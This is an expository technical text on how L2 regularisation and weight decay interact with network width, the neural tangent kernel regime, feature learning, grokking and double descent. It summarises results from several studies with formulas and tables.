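L2 regularisation adds the penalty (λ/2)|θ|² to the training loss, where |θ|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. Each step of gradient descent then also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, which is why the method is also called weight decay. This shrinkage continues throughout training, so a penalty with no visible effect in the first thousand steps can still change the kernel substantially later.

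### Distance from zero and distance from the start

A ridge in kernel regression corresponds to a different penalty, on the distance from the initial weights θ⁰. If a linearised network minimises the squared loss plus (λ/2)|θ − θ⁰|², its prediction is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

When the initial output f₀ is zero, this is exactly kernel regression with a ridge of λ. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) proves that gradient descent with this penalty leads to the same solution in a sufficiently wide network.

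In a wide network, an L2 penalty on the weights is much larger than a penalty on their distance from initialisation. For example, the toy network f = (u · v)/√n at width 10,000 starts with weights whose total squared length is about 20,000, but they need to move a squared distance of only about 0.5 to change the output from 0 to 1. A penalty on distance therefore keeps the weights near their initial values, whereas an L2 penalty can be reduced a great deal by shrinking them.

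Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, asked which penalty leaves the solution of gradient flow unchanged as λ goes to zero. In the kernel regime, the penalty on distance from the start does so and L2 in general does not. Once the network learns features, both shift the solution. Their smallest example is f = θ₁θ₂x with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1. Suppose the weights start at (2, 0), where the kernel is θ₁² + θ₂² = 4:

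| Vanishingly weak penalty on | Final weights | Final kernel |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (gradient flow) | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.5 |
| distance from the start | (2.11, 0.47) | 4.7 |
| distance from zero (L2) | (1, 1) | 2.0 |

All three solutions fit the example, but only L2 ends far from gradient flow.

### The toy network with an L2 penalty

For the toy network with a positive target y, the penalised loss is

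(f − y)²/2 + (λ/2)(|u|² + |v|²).

Since |u|² + |v|² is at least 2|u · v|, and equals it when u = v, the cheapest way to produce a positive output f costs λ√n f. Minimising (f − y)²/2 + λ√n f gives

f = y − λ√n, or 0 if that is negative,

and the kernel at the minimum is Θ = 2f/√n. For y = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 100, the output is 0.9 and the kernel is 0.18, although it began near 2. At width 10,000, the same λ gives an output of 0. A fixed penalty thus moves the kernel at any width, and in a wide enough network it wipes out the learned function altogether.

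Weakening the penalty does not preserve the kernel either. As λ goes to zero at width 100, the output at the minimum approaches 1 and the kernel approaches 0.2. Training without any penalty leaves the kernel at about 2.01. What λ controls is how long the change takes. The quantity Θ² − 4f²/n, constant under gradient flow without a penalty, now decays as e^(−4λt). The following values are for λ = 0.01 and y = 1, starting from an output of 0 and a kernel of 2:

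| Time t | Output, n = 100 | Kernel, n = 100 | Output, infinite width | Kernel, infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 0.99 | 1.64 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.0007 |

Up to time 50 the two networks are almost indistinguishable, and both have nearly fitted the target. Later the finite network settles at its minimum, while the infinitely wide one loses its fit to the target.

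### Infinite width and the time scale 1/λ

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, derived this behaviour for a broad class of networks. They assumed that multiplying all weights by a positive number α multiplies the output by α^k. The toy network has k = 2, and a ReLU network without bias terms has k equal to its number of weight layers. For squared loss in the NTK parameterisation, the infinitely wide network obeys

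df(x)/dt = −e^(−2(k−1)λt) Σₐ Θ₀(x, xₐ)(f(xₐ) − yₐ) − kλ f(x),

where Θ₀ is the initial kernel. The derivation relies on the conjectured counting rule of Dyer and Gur-Ari. The whole kernel shrinks by the same factor, so its eigenvectors and the ratios of its eigenvalues stay fixed, and the network learns no features. If k is at least 2, the outputs on the training data eventually decay to zero. A linear model with a fixed kernel, which has k = 1, instead converges to the ridge solution and stays there.

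The equation also shows why a penalised network can predict well before it decays. Solving it for an input outside the training set gives

f(x, t) = Θ₀(x, X)K⁻¹ f(X, t) + e^(−kλt) [f₀(x) − Θ₀(x, X)K⁻¹ f₀(X)],

where K is the initial kernel matrix. The bracket is the remainder of the random initial function, which persists for ever in an unpenalised network. With k = 2, it has shrunk to 14% of its initial size by time 1/λ, and its contribution to the variance to about 2%. If λ is small, the outputs f(X, t) on the training data are then still close to the targets for all patterns with large eigenvalues. A single network stopped at this point comes close to the kernel predictor, much as if it had been centred.

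Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found the same time scale in experiments with finite networks. They trained a fully connected network on 512 MNIST digits, and a wide residual network and smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The number of steps needed to come within half a percentage point of the best test accuracy was proportional to 1/(ηλ) across six orders of magnitude of ηλ. With a fixed number of steps, accuracy was highest at one value of λ. When they lengthened training in proportion to 1/λ, accuracy improved as λ fell and then levelled off, often above the accuracy of networks trained without a penalty. This took up to 5,000 passes through the data for a residual network that people usually train for about 300.

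This relation provides a way to choose λ with little compute. A short run with a strong penalty gives t*, the time of peak accuracy, and so the constant c = λt*. A good penalty for a training budget T is then c/T. For the residual network, c was about 0.0066, and training with the predicted penalty gave an accuracy within 0.4 points of that reached with the tuned penalty.

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari also compared the infinite-width formula with a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width 100,000. The training loss followed the formula until after the loss had reached its minimum. The network's output then failed to decay to zero, which they attributed to the network's finite width. The toy network at width 100 departs from its infinite-width limit in the same way.

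Whether the kernel and the output collapse to zero depends on how the network and the penalty scale with width. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) confirms that they do in the NTK parameterisation, but finds a nonzero end state at infinite width under a scaling that preserves feature learning. In the toy network, if f = (u · v)/n and the penalty is divided by n, the regularised loss is minimised at f = y − λ for any width.

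Some theorems do place regularised networks in the kernel regime. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves that wide networks with a positive penalty on their parameters stay close to their linearisation, with weights within a fixed distance of their initial values. Such a bound cannot cover a fixed L2 penalty in the NTK parameterisation, because u and v in the toy network start with lengths of about √n and shrink substantially. *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) obtains NTK-type convergence with weight decay and noisy gradients, using a scaling factor α. The loss falls exponentially to a floor proportional to 1/α², so the kernel description improves as α grows.

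### L2 regularisation in the 2020 study

Lee and colleagues searched values of λ from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, as well as zero, and chose among them by validation accuracy. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracies in percent for single networks trained with squared loss, with the standard parameterisation before the slash and the NTK parameterisation after it:

| Training | FCN | CNN-VEC | CNN-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
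| Base network | 47.8 / 46.2 | 56.7 / 60.7 | 80.3 / 80.6 |
| Large learning rate and early stopping | 49.1 / 49.2 | 63.5 / 61.6 | 80.9 / 82.4 |
| L2 | 49.8 / 54.3 | 57.2 / 61.3 | 81.7 / 81.2 |
| L2 and early stopping | 49.8 / 54.3 | 67.1 / 75.9 | 81.1 / 81.2 |
| L2 and large learning rate | 55.3 / 55.1 | 62.2 / 76.9 | 83.7 / 82.4 |
| L2, large learning rate and early stopping | 55.3 / 55.4 | 69.0 / 77.5 | 83.0 / 82.4 |
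| Kernel predictor (NTK) | 58.1 / 58.3 | 66.6 / 66.8 | 77.0 / 77.0 |

Differences of less than a point mean little here. Allowing early stopping lowered the CNN-GAP result in two cases, which can happen because the selection used validation accuracy rather than test accuracy.

In the NTK parameterisation, L2 alone raised the FCN's score by eight points, but no setting in the table made it outperform its kernel. This is consistent with the penalty mainly removing the random initial function, since centring alone had closed nearly half of the gap to the kernel.

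The CNN-VEC results need another explanation. In the NTK parameterisation, L2 alone raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, as did a large learning rate with early stopping. L2 combined with early stopping raised it by 15 points, to nine points above the kernel's accuracy. A large learning rate could replace early stopping. Combined with L2, it gave 76.9% accuracy even though training continued until the network fitted its training data. In the standard parameterisation, adding L2 to a large learning rate helped only when training also stopped early.

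When a CNN-VEC in the NTK parameterisation was linearised, which keeps its kernel fixed, L2 and early stopping raised its accuracy only from 55.9% to 58.5%. Nearly all of the 15-point gain must therefore depend on the kernel changing during training. That does not explain why this architecture benefits so much more than the others, or why L2 helps only with early stopping or a large learning rate. Lee and colleagues left the interaction as an open question. Early stopping may also make it possible to use penalties strong enough to prevent the network from fitting its training images, so the stopping time itself need not account for the whole gain.

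The size of the effect also depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, the CNN-VEC in the NTK parameterisation started at 67.1% accuracy. A large learning rate with early stopping raised this to 73.2%, and adding L2 raised it only to 74.1%, below the best result with squared loss. In the FCN with the standard parameterisation, L2 and early stopping lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 54.0%.

### A penalty that scales with the width

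L2 helped the FCN by eight points in the NTK parameterisation but by only two in the standard one. If a layer receives n inputs, its weight matrices in the two versions are related by W_std = W_NTK/√n, so the same λ penalises the standard version n times less. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed the layer-wise penalty

(λ/2) Σ_l n_l |W_l|²,

where W_l is the weight matrix of layer l in the standard parameterisation and n_l the number of inputs to each of its units. This equals the ordinary L2 penalty on the equivalent network in the NTK parameterisation. It improved on ordinary L2 in tests with an FCN and with narrower versions of the two convolutional networks, all trained at large learning rates.

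Part of the original difference may arise because the search did not include ordinary penalties as strong as the strongest layer-wise ones. Every layer of the FCN receives either 3,072 or 2,048 inputs, so its layer-wise penalty is almost the same as an ordinary one with λ two to three thousand times larger. The search ended at λ = 10⁻³ in both parameterisations, but that value in the standard parameterisation corresponds to only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the NTK parameterisation.

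Lee and colleagues also tried penalising the distance from the initial weights, in the NTK parameterisation at four times the critical learning rate. Peak accuracy stayed flat as λ increased, then fell once the penalty limited what the network could fit. In a wide network, this penalty acts like a ridge on the kernel. A ridge mainly protects against noise, and CIFAR-10 labels contain little of it. The benefit of L2 in these experiments therefore depends on pulling the weights towards zero, not just on limiting how far they move.

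### A task where the regularised network needs less data

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that a regularised network can learn from far fewer examples than its NTK needs. Each input in their task has d coordinates. The first two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when it is −1, each with equal probability. The other d − 2 are random signs unrelated to the label.

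A ReLU network needs only four hidden units for this task. They compute the positive and negative parts of the first two coordinates, and the network outputs |x₁| − |x₂|. Wei and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer of at least four units, trained on N examples with logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) and a very weak L2 penalty. At the global minimum of this regularised loss, the network's error rate on new inputs is at most of order √(d/N), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. With up to d² examples, any predictor of the form Σₐ cₐ k(x, xₐ), where k is the network's NTK, almost certainly misclassifies a constant fraction of new inputs. This holds for every ridge penalty, stopping time and relative scale of the two layers' initial weights.

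The proof of the upper bound uses the margin, which is the smallest amount by which the network gets a training example right, relative to the size of its weights. A weak L2 penalty selects the solution with the largest margin, which favours the few informative units. The NTK spreads its weight over infinitely many random features. Concentrating that weight on the few informative ones would require a function with a very large norm, so the NTK fits the training set largely through the uninformative coordinates.

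The result concerns the global minimum, which gradient descent may not find. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent finds it in a polynomial number of steps for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, but only under smoothness conditions that ReLU does not meet. Their theory also gives no reason to expect an intermediate width to be best. The largest achievable margin never falls as width grows, so their bound on the test error does not get worse.

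### How weight decay makes a finite network learn features

At infinite width in the NTK parameterisation, L2 shrinks the kernel evenly. In a finite network, the error that the penalty leaves on the training data also acts on the kernel. For the toy network,

dΘ/dt = −(4/n) f(f − y) − 2λΘ.

The penalty holds f slightly below y, so the first term is positive and raises the kernel, while the second lowers it. Only the first term has a factor of 1/n, so in a wider network the kernel must fall further before the two balance. If λ√n is well below the target, reaching this balance takes a time of about ln(n)/(4λ), so the delay grows only logarithmically with width, as it does in the catapult mechanism.

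Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, extended this argument to many patterns at once. Grokking is a sharp improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training set. While the kernel is nearly constant, the training error that remains along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ is

f − y = −kλy/(μ + kλ),

where f and y are now the components of the output and the target along that eigenvector. The relative error is largest for patterns that the current features represent poorly. In a network with one hidden layer, this error can strengthen the kernel in the directions of the targets while decay weakens it everywhere. The relative sizes of the eigenvalues then change, which an even shrinkage could never achieve.

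Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo a prime number, with an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates (η) and penalties (λ). After the network had fitted its training data, the kernel continued to align with the periodic functions that solve the task. The time until the network generalised was proportional to 1/(ηλ) when the penalty was weak, and too strong a penalty prevented learning. The same relation held for a small transformer. The theory assumes, rather than derives, that the remaining error strengthens the kernel in the relevant directions. Pracher and colleagues also point out that some linear models with fixed features generalise after a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), so the timing alone is not evidence of feature learning.

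Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this change in individual units in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*. They trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units on four points from a one-dimensional function, starting in the kernel regime. The network fitted the points by epoch 447, while the units' weight vectors still pointed in many directions. Weight decay then shrank the units until about epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000 the active units had gathered into two tight groups, and the learned function closely matched the target. A network whose units share a few directions behaves like a much narrower one, so this network's effective width fell even though it still had 200 units.

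*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) likewise finds that weight decay sets the speed of feature learning, and that a very large width can slow it. However, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which delayed generalisation persists without weight decay.

### Weight decay and width in language models

Large language models usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. These models also contain normalisation layers, which make the output largely insensitive to the length of many weight matrices. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) argues that decay then acts mainly as a second learning rate. The weights settle at a length proportional to √(η/λ), so each step changes them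 by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ).

This matters when people tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. When the width grows by a factor of m, the maximal-update parameterisation divides the hidden layers' learning rate η by m. In LLaMA-style models, Kosson and colleagues found that the best base learning rate carried over well only if they also multiplied the weight decay coefficient λ by m, which keeps ηλ constant. The assumptions behind the parameterisation held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay kept the relative change in the representations similar across widths.

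In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that λ should depend less strongly on width. They measured the largest singular value of the weight matrices, which is the most a matrix can stretch an input, and found it roughly proportional to √(η/λ) · n^0.75. With η proportional to 1/n, keeping this value constant requires λ to grow as √n. The layer-wise penalty of Lee and colleagues and the rule of Kosson and colleagues both grow in proportion to n, but the first reproduces the penalty of an equivalent network, while the second controls the size of the updates.

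Training length complicates both rules, because larger models usually train for more steps. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) considers training for a number of steps proportional to n². If ηλ stays constant, the total decay over training grows with width, and the best learning rate drifts downwards. Making ηλ proportional to 1/n² nearly removed the drift, but the shape of the loss curve around the best learning rate still changed with width. The paper does not settle which scaling is right, and notes that different widths may benefit from different total amounts of decay.

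## When does test performance fall as width grows?

Test accuracy usually improves as networks grow wider. A well-known exception, double descent, occurs near the width at which a network is just large enough to fit its training data. Lee and colleagues found a different exception in their flattened convolutional network, CNN-VEC, which did best at an intermediate width even though every width they compared was large enough to fit the data.

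### Double descent

In double descent, test error first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which the model can fit the training data exactly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in 2019.

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose N training examples have p independent, normally distributed features, and the targets contain noise of variance σ². If several sets of weights fit the data exactly, take the one with the smallest squared length. On average, fitting the noise then adds this much to the test error:

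σ² p/(N − p − 1) if p < N − 1, and σ² N/(p − N − 1) if p > N + 1.

With 100 examples and noise of variance σ², fitting the noise adds an error of about σ² at 50 features, 10σ² at 90, 11σ² at 110, σ² at 200 and 0.1σ² at 1,000. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, there is little choice of weights, and they must be very large to reproduce the noise. With more features, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the smallest of these adds less error.

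*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that neural networks' test error on MNIST digits fell steadily with width when the training labels had no added noise. With 10% or 20% label noise, the error peaked around the interpolation threshold and fell again in wider networks. According to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), the largest models often have the lowest error in a double descent curve. Double descent is therefore a reason to avoid widths near the threshold, but not to avoid very large ones.

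### The width sweeps of 2020

Lee and colleagues varied the width of their three architectures on CIFAR-10, in both parameterisations. They tried five L2 penalties (λ = 0, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³) and eight learning rates, from a quarter of the critical value to 32 times it. They plot the best accuracy separately with and without L2, and with and without learning rates above the critical value. For each combination, they plot one curve for networks trained until they fitted their data and another that allows early stopping at the best validation accuracy.

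Accuracy rose steadily with width for FCN and CNN-GAP in both parameterisations. For CNN-VEC in the NTK parameterisation, it was highest at an intermediate width. Other remarks in the study link this peak to L2 regularisation. Lee and colleagues tested their layer-wise penalty on a CNN-VEC with only 64 channels because L2 helps more at moderate width in the NTK parameterisation. They also note that CNN-VEC's gain over its kernel is largest at moderate width. The search always included λ = 0, so wide networks could be trained without the penalty if it reduced accuracy. The benefit of the penalty must therefore have shrunk as width grew.

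The peak in accuracy is well supported only for the NTK parameterisation, because the evidence for the standard parameterisation is inconsistent. The main text lists CNN-VEC among the cases where accuracy rose steadily, but the caption of the standard-parameterisation plots describes results as showing "surprising non-monotonic behavior". That caption is almost identical to the one for the NTK parameterisation, so the remark may have been left in by mistake.

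A parameter count shows why this peak is not double descent. With n channels, CNN-VEC has about 63n² + 10,267n weights. The training set has 45,000 images with ten target values each, or 450,000 targets. The weights outnumber the targets from about 36 channels upwards. There are twice as many weights as targets at 64 channels and nearly 50 times as many at the base width of 512. At these widths, the network has enough parameters to fit its training data, although a strong penalty or early stopping can still prevent it from doing so.

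The penalty strengths in the search were a factor of 100 apart, which is coarse for comparing widths. In the toy network f = (u · v)/√n, a penalty of strength λ lowers the output by λ√n, so the best λ depends on the width. At some widths, the nearest value tested may have been up to ten times too strong or too weak, which could shift or exaggerate a peak in test performance.

The steady improvement of the other architectures has also been shown only for the widths in the sweep. A single CNN-GAP with 512 channels beats its kernel predictor, so its accuracy should eventually fall towards the kernel's as width grows, if the learning rate stays small.

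Lee and colleagues cite two earlier observations of similar behaviour, one in Bayesian networks and one by Andreassen and Dyer in a flattened convolutional network. However, Andreassen and Dyer write that their networks do not perform worse as the number of channels increases. The early lead of their finite networks is weak evidence for a best width, because it is a lead over each network's own linearisation, not over networks of other widths.

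### Rising error without label noise

*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives a clearer example with a much simpler task. Networks with one hidden layer learn a target consisting of a single neuron, y = φ(b · x), from N = 200 training examples, each with d = 20 inputs and no label noise. Gradient descent runs at a learning rate of 0.001 until the training error falls below 10⁻⁸, so all the networks fit the data almost exactly.

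A network of width n has n(d + 1) weights, which equals the number of training examples at a width of about 10. In the standard parameterisation, E and colleagues found that the test error rose between widths of about 10 and 200, whereas double descent would predict a fall over this range. The error then approached that of a random feature model, in which the hidden units are fixed and only the output weights are trained.

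The training curves differ in the same way. At width 30, with 19 inputs, the network first behaved like the random feature model. Most of its output weights then shrank to nearly zero while a few neurons remained active, and the test error fell further. At width 2,000, the network followed the random feature model throughout training. E and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees this behaviour for sufficiently wide networks whose output weights start at zero.

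The rise in test error depends on the scaling. When E and colleagues repeated the comparison with mean-field scaling, which divides the output by n and multiplies the learning rate by n, test error hardly changed with width. The target also matters, because a single active neuron can represent it. E and colleagues regard the training dynamics as typical of targets that a few neurons can approximate well, which may not include natural images.

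The width comparison by Vyas and colleagues, described earlier, did show such a rise on small image datasets.

### Label noise and a fixed penalty

Wrong labels can also make an intermediate width best. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that wrong labels can make test loss rise at large widths, which they call the final ascent. As width grows, the loss then either follows a U shape or goes through double descent and rises once more. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, and a residual network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

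The amount of label noise needed for a final ascent varied widely. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images in each training set, squared loss and 20% wrong labels, the residual network showed ordinary double descent at λ = 0.0005 but a final ascent at λ = 0.001. On the full dataset, with cross-entropy and λ = 0.0005, a final ascent appeared when 30% of the labels were wrong in a way that depended on the class, as human mistakes often do, but not when 40% were wrong at random.

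More data weakened the final ascent. On MNIST with 60% wrong labels, it appeared when Xue and colleagues used a twentieth of the images but not when they used half. Training methods designed to resist wrong labels strengthened it. One of these methods, ELR, produced a final ascent on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with 40% of labels wrong at random. Without ELR, none appeared even with 60% wrong labels and a fifth of the data.

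It may seem odd that stronger regularisation makes the rise more visible. Xue and colleagues also analysed a linear network with a fixed random hidden layer, trained with a ridge on far more examples than it has inputs. Let r = n/d be the ratio of width to input dimension, write the ridge as sN/d, and let κ = σ²d/N measure the noise relative to the number of examples. When the hidden layer is much wider than the input, their model's test error is close to

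(s² + κr²)/(r + s)².

The s² term comes from shrinking the signal and falls as the width grows, while the κr² term comes from fitting noise and rises. For s = 10 and κ = 0.5, the error is lowest at r = 20, at about 1/3, and rises to 1/2 at infinite width. It rises because the combined strength of the hidden features grows with their number, so a fixed ridge has less effect in a wider network. If the ridge grows in proportion to the width, with s = κr, the error stays at 1/3 at every large width.

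The neural network curves of Xue and colleagues also keep λ fixed across widths, so their final rise may partly reflect a penalty that becomes too weak. A weak penalty cannot easily explain the CNN-VEC peak, because Lee and colleagues could choose a different λ at each width and CIFAR-10's labels contain little noise.

### A network with a formula for the best width

Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, calculated how the best width depends on the amount of data. Their network has one hidden layer whose units square their weighted inputs. Training adjusts only the weights into that layer, using squared loss and an L2 penalty, while the output weights stay fixed. The target is also a quadratic function of the d inputs, and the labels are noisy. The target combines many directions, and the strength of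 the i-th falls as i^(−γ), with γ > ½.

With a weak penalty and a number of examples N between d and d², the test error changes with the width n as follows, up to constant factors:

| Width | Test error proportional to |
|---|---|
| below (N/d)^(1/(2γ)) | n^(−(2γ−1)) |
| between (N/d)^(1/(2γ)) and N/d | nd/N |
| above N/d | N/(nd), until it levels off |

For d = 400, γ = 1.25 and N = 40,000 examples, the test error falls until the width n reaches roughly 6, rises until about 100 and then falls again. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the number of weights, nd, equals the number of examples. This is double descent, but the second fall does not necessarily return the error to its earlier minimum. With more than d² examples (but fewer than d^(1+2γ)), the error does not fall a second time. It rises until n = d and stays at that level in wider networks.

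Girardin and colleagues derived these laws using a method from statistical physics that is not yet rigorous. The calculation assumes that training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss. Simulations with 400 inputs closely matched the predicted errors.

With an L2 penalty of the right strength, the error falls with width and levels off instead of rising. A sufficiently wide network then learns at the best rate any method could achieve. A network with a weak penalty reaches the same rate at its optimal width. Limited width and L2 are therefore interchangeable in this model, whereas the CNN-VEC peak depends on L2. The rise in error also occurs in networks too narrow to fit the noisy labels, unlike the fall in CNN-VEC's accuracy.

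### Other recent sweeps

In recent experiments on common architectures, greater width mostly improved test performance. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) varied depth and width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Increasing the width from narrow to moderate substantially lowered the test loss, especially in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, the loss first fell and then rose as depth, rather than width, increased. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, likewise found that larger models beyond the interpolation threshold generalised better.

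*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) found that, under the maximal-update parameterisation, test loss was higher at finite width than in the infinite-width limit. The infinitely wide network still learns features under this scaling, so reducing the width mainly adds random variation to the predictions.

### Where a peak has and has not appeared

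Test performance was best at an intermediate width, or fell over a range of larger widths, in these settings:

- CNN-VEC on CIFAR-10 in the NTK parameterisation, with squared loss and L2 available.
- Networks with one hidden layer learning a single neuron, in the standard parameterisation at a small learning rate.
- The convolutional networks of Vyas and colleagues on small image datasets, in the NTK parameterisation.
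- Networks trained on many wrong labels with a fixed L2 penalty, especially with little data.
- Quadratic networks with noisy labels and a weak L2 penalty.

Performance did not fall within the widths tried, or predicted, in these settings:

- FCN and CNN-GAP on CIFAR-10, in either parameterisation.
- CNN-VEC in the standard parameterisation, according to the main text of the 2020 study.
- The single-neuron task under mean-field scaling, where width made little difference.
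- MNIST networks trained without added label noise.
- Normalised residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- Quadratic networks with an L2 penalty of the right strength.

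## Why would an intermediate width be best?

Widening a network in the NTK parameterisation changes its test error in two ways. It lowers the initialisation variance, which reduces the error, and it brings the network closer to the kernel regime, which removes any benefit from feature learning. On a task where feature learning helps, the error can therefore be lowest at an intermediate width. This is the leading explanation for the peak in CNN-VEC's accuracy. It would also explain why other networks keep improving as they widen, because both changes then lower the error if feature learning does not help.

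### What widening gains

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks of different widths to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They used 10,000 MNIST images, each reduced to its first ten principal components. Beyond the interpolation threshold, the error of single networks fell slowly with width, towards an estimated plateau of 5.4%. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks gave nearly the same error at every width beyond the threshold. Almost all of the gain from widening therefore came from reducing the variation in outputs caused by random initialisation.

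The split into bias and variance applies to squared error, but Geiger and colleagues argued that something similar holds for classification. A random change in the output shifts the decision boundary, where the output changes sign. To first order, the mistakes this shift adds in some runs cancel those it removes in others, leaving an average change in the error rate proportional to the square of the shift. Since the output fluctuates by about 1/√n at width n, a single network's error rate exceeds that of the averaged network by about 1/n.

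Limited compute is another reason to prefer an intermediate width, independent of features. The compute needed to train a deep fully connected network grows roughly as the square of its width n, so doubling the width takes about as much compute as training four networks of the original width. Averaging those four networks divides the variance by four, whereas doubling the width only halves it. Geiger and colleagues therefore suggested averaging several networks with widths slightly above the interpolation threshold when compute is limited.

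### What widening loses

The amount of feature learning depends on the width and on the scale of the output. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* studies predictors of the form

F(x) = α (f(x) − f₀(x)),

where f is a network in the NTK parameterisation, f₀ is its initial output and α is the output scale. With a small α, the weights have to move further to produce an output of a given size, so the kernel changes more.

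For the toy network this effect has a closed form. Let F = α(u · v)/√n, start from an output of 0 and a kernel of 2, and divide the loss by α² so that the scale does not affect the initial speed of training. The earlier calculation then gives, for a target of 1,

Θ_end = 2√(1 + 1/(α²n)).

The final kernel depends only on the product α√n:

| Width n | Final kernel, α = 1 | Final kernel, α = 0.1 | Final kernel, α = 1/√n |
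|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.01 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.001 | 2.10 | 2.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.0001 | 2.01 | 2.83 |

Widening the network moves it into the kernel regime if α stays fixed, but when α shrinks as 1/√n, the kernel grows by 41% regardless of width.

A scaling argument extends this to deep networks. The hidden activations move at a rate of about 1/(α√n), and a network in the kernel regime fits its data in a time that does not depend on width. When α√n is large, the network fits the data before its activations have moved much, whereas when α√n is small, the activations must change substantially first. The crossover is therefore at α of order 1/√n.

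Experiments on fully connected networks with three hidden layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST, were consistent with this. Across 11 orders of magnitude in α, the relative change in the kernel followed a single curve when plotted against α√n. The test errors at different widths also fell on one curve after rescaling.

Ensembles show the two effects of width separately. With α√n fixed, the ensemble's error hardly depended on width, so width mattered only through the variance. With α fixed, the ensemble in the earlier digit experiment had its lowest error at a finite width beyond the interpolation threshold, and its error rose slightly at larger widths. Averaging had removed most of the variance, so this rise had to come from the bias. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* attributes the rise to the transition from feature learning to the kernel regime.

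The learning rate also matters. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of examples and the input dimension. They took two gradient steps on the hidden weights, with learning rates proportional to n^a and n^b, where a and b lie between 0 and ½. The second step adds b/(½ − a) directions to the weights, rounded down. This number is four when a = 0.4 and b = 0.45, and zero when the learning rates do not grow with width.

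### Where feature learning helps

A best width requires that feature learning improve the predictions, and it does not always do so. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* compared the two regimes on two-class tasks with 10,000 training images:

| Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | MNIST, EMNIST letters, CIFAR-10 | kernel |
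| Fully connected, 3 or 9 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | kernel |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | MNIST, first 10 principal components | feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | feature learning |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | unclear |

The fully connected results agree with those of Lee and colleagues, whose fully connected ensembles were no better than the kernel. If finite networks have no advantage over the kernel, nothing offsets the gain from lower variance, so accuracy should rise steadily with width, as it did. Feature learning did better in only one fully connected setting, which used the same reduced digits on which the ensemble performed best at a finite width.

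The evidence is less direct for CNN-VEC because it comes from convolutional networks that averaged their final feature map over positions, as CNN-GAP does. In later work on MNIST, the same group found that the error of a convolutional network fell as N^(−1/2) with feature learning and as N^(−1/3) in the kernel regime, where N is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples with feature learning and eight times as many in the kernel regime. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also describes infinite-width networks as better than finite ones in many situations, but with counterexamples.

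### How the balance depends on the amount of data

In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) studied the two effects on a simple regression task. The inputs lay on a sphere, in ten dimensions for the main experiments, and the target was a polynomial of degree 1 to 4 that depended on a single direction. The ReLU networks had widths from 30 to about 2,150 and learned from 30 to 10,000 examples. Each setting combined 20 datasets with 20 initialisations. Training normally continued until the networks fitted their data almost exactly, without early stopping.

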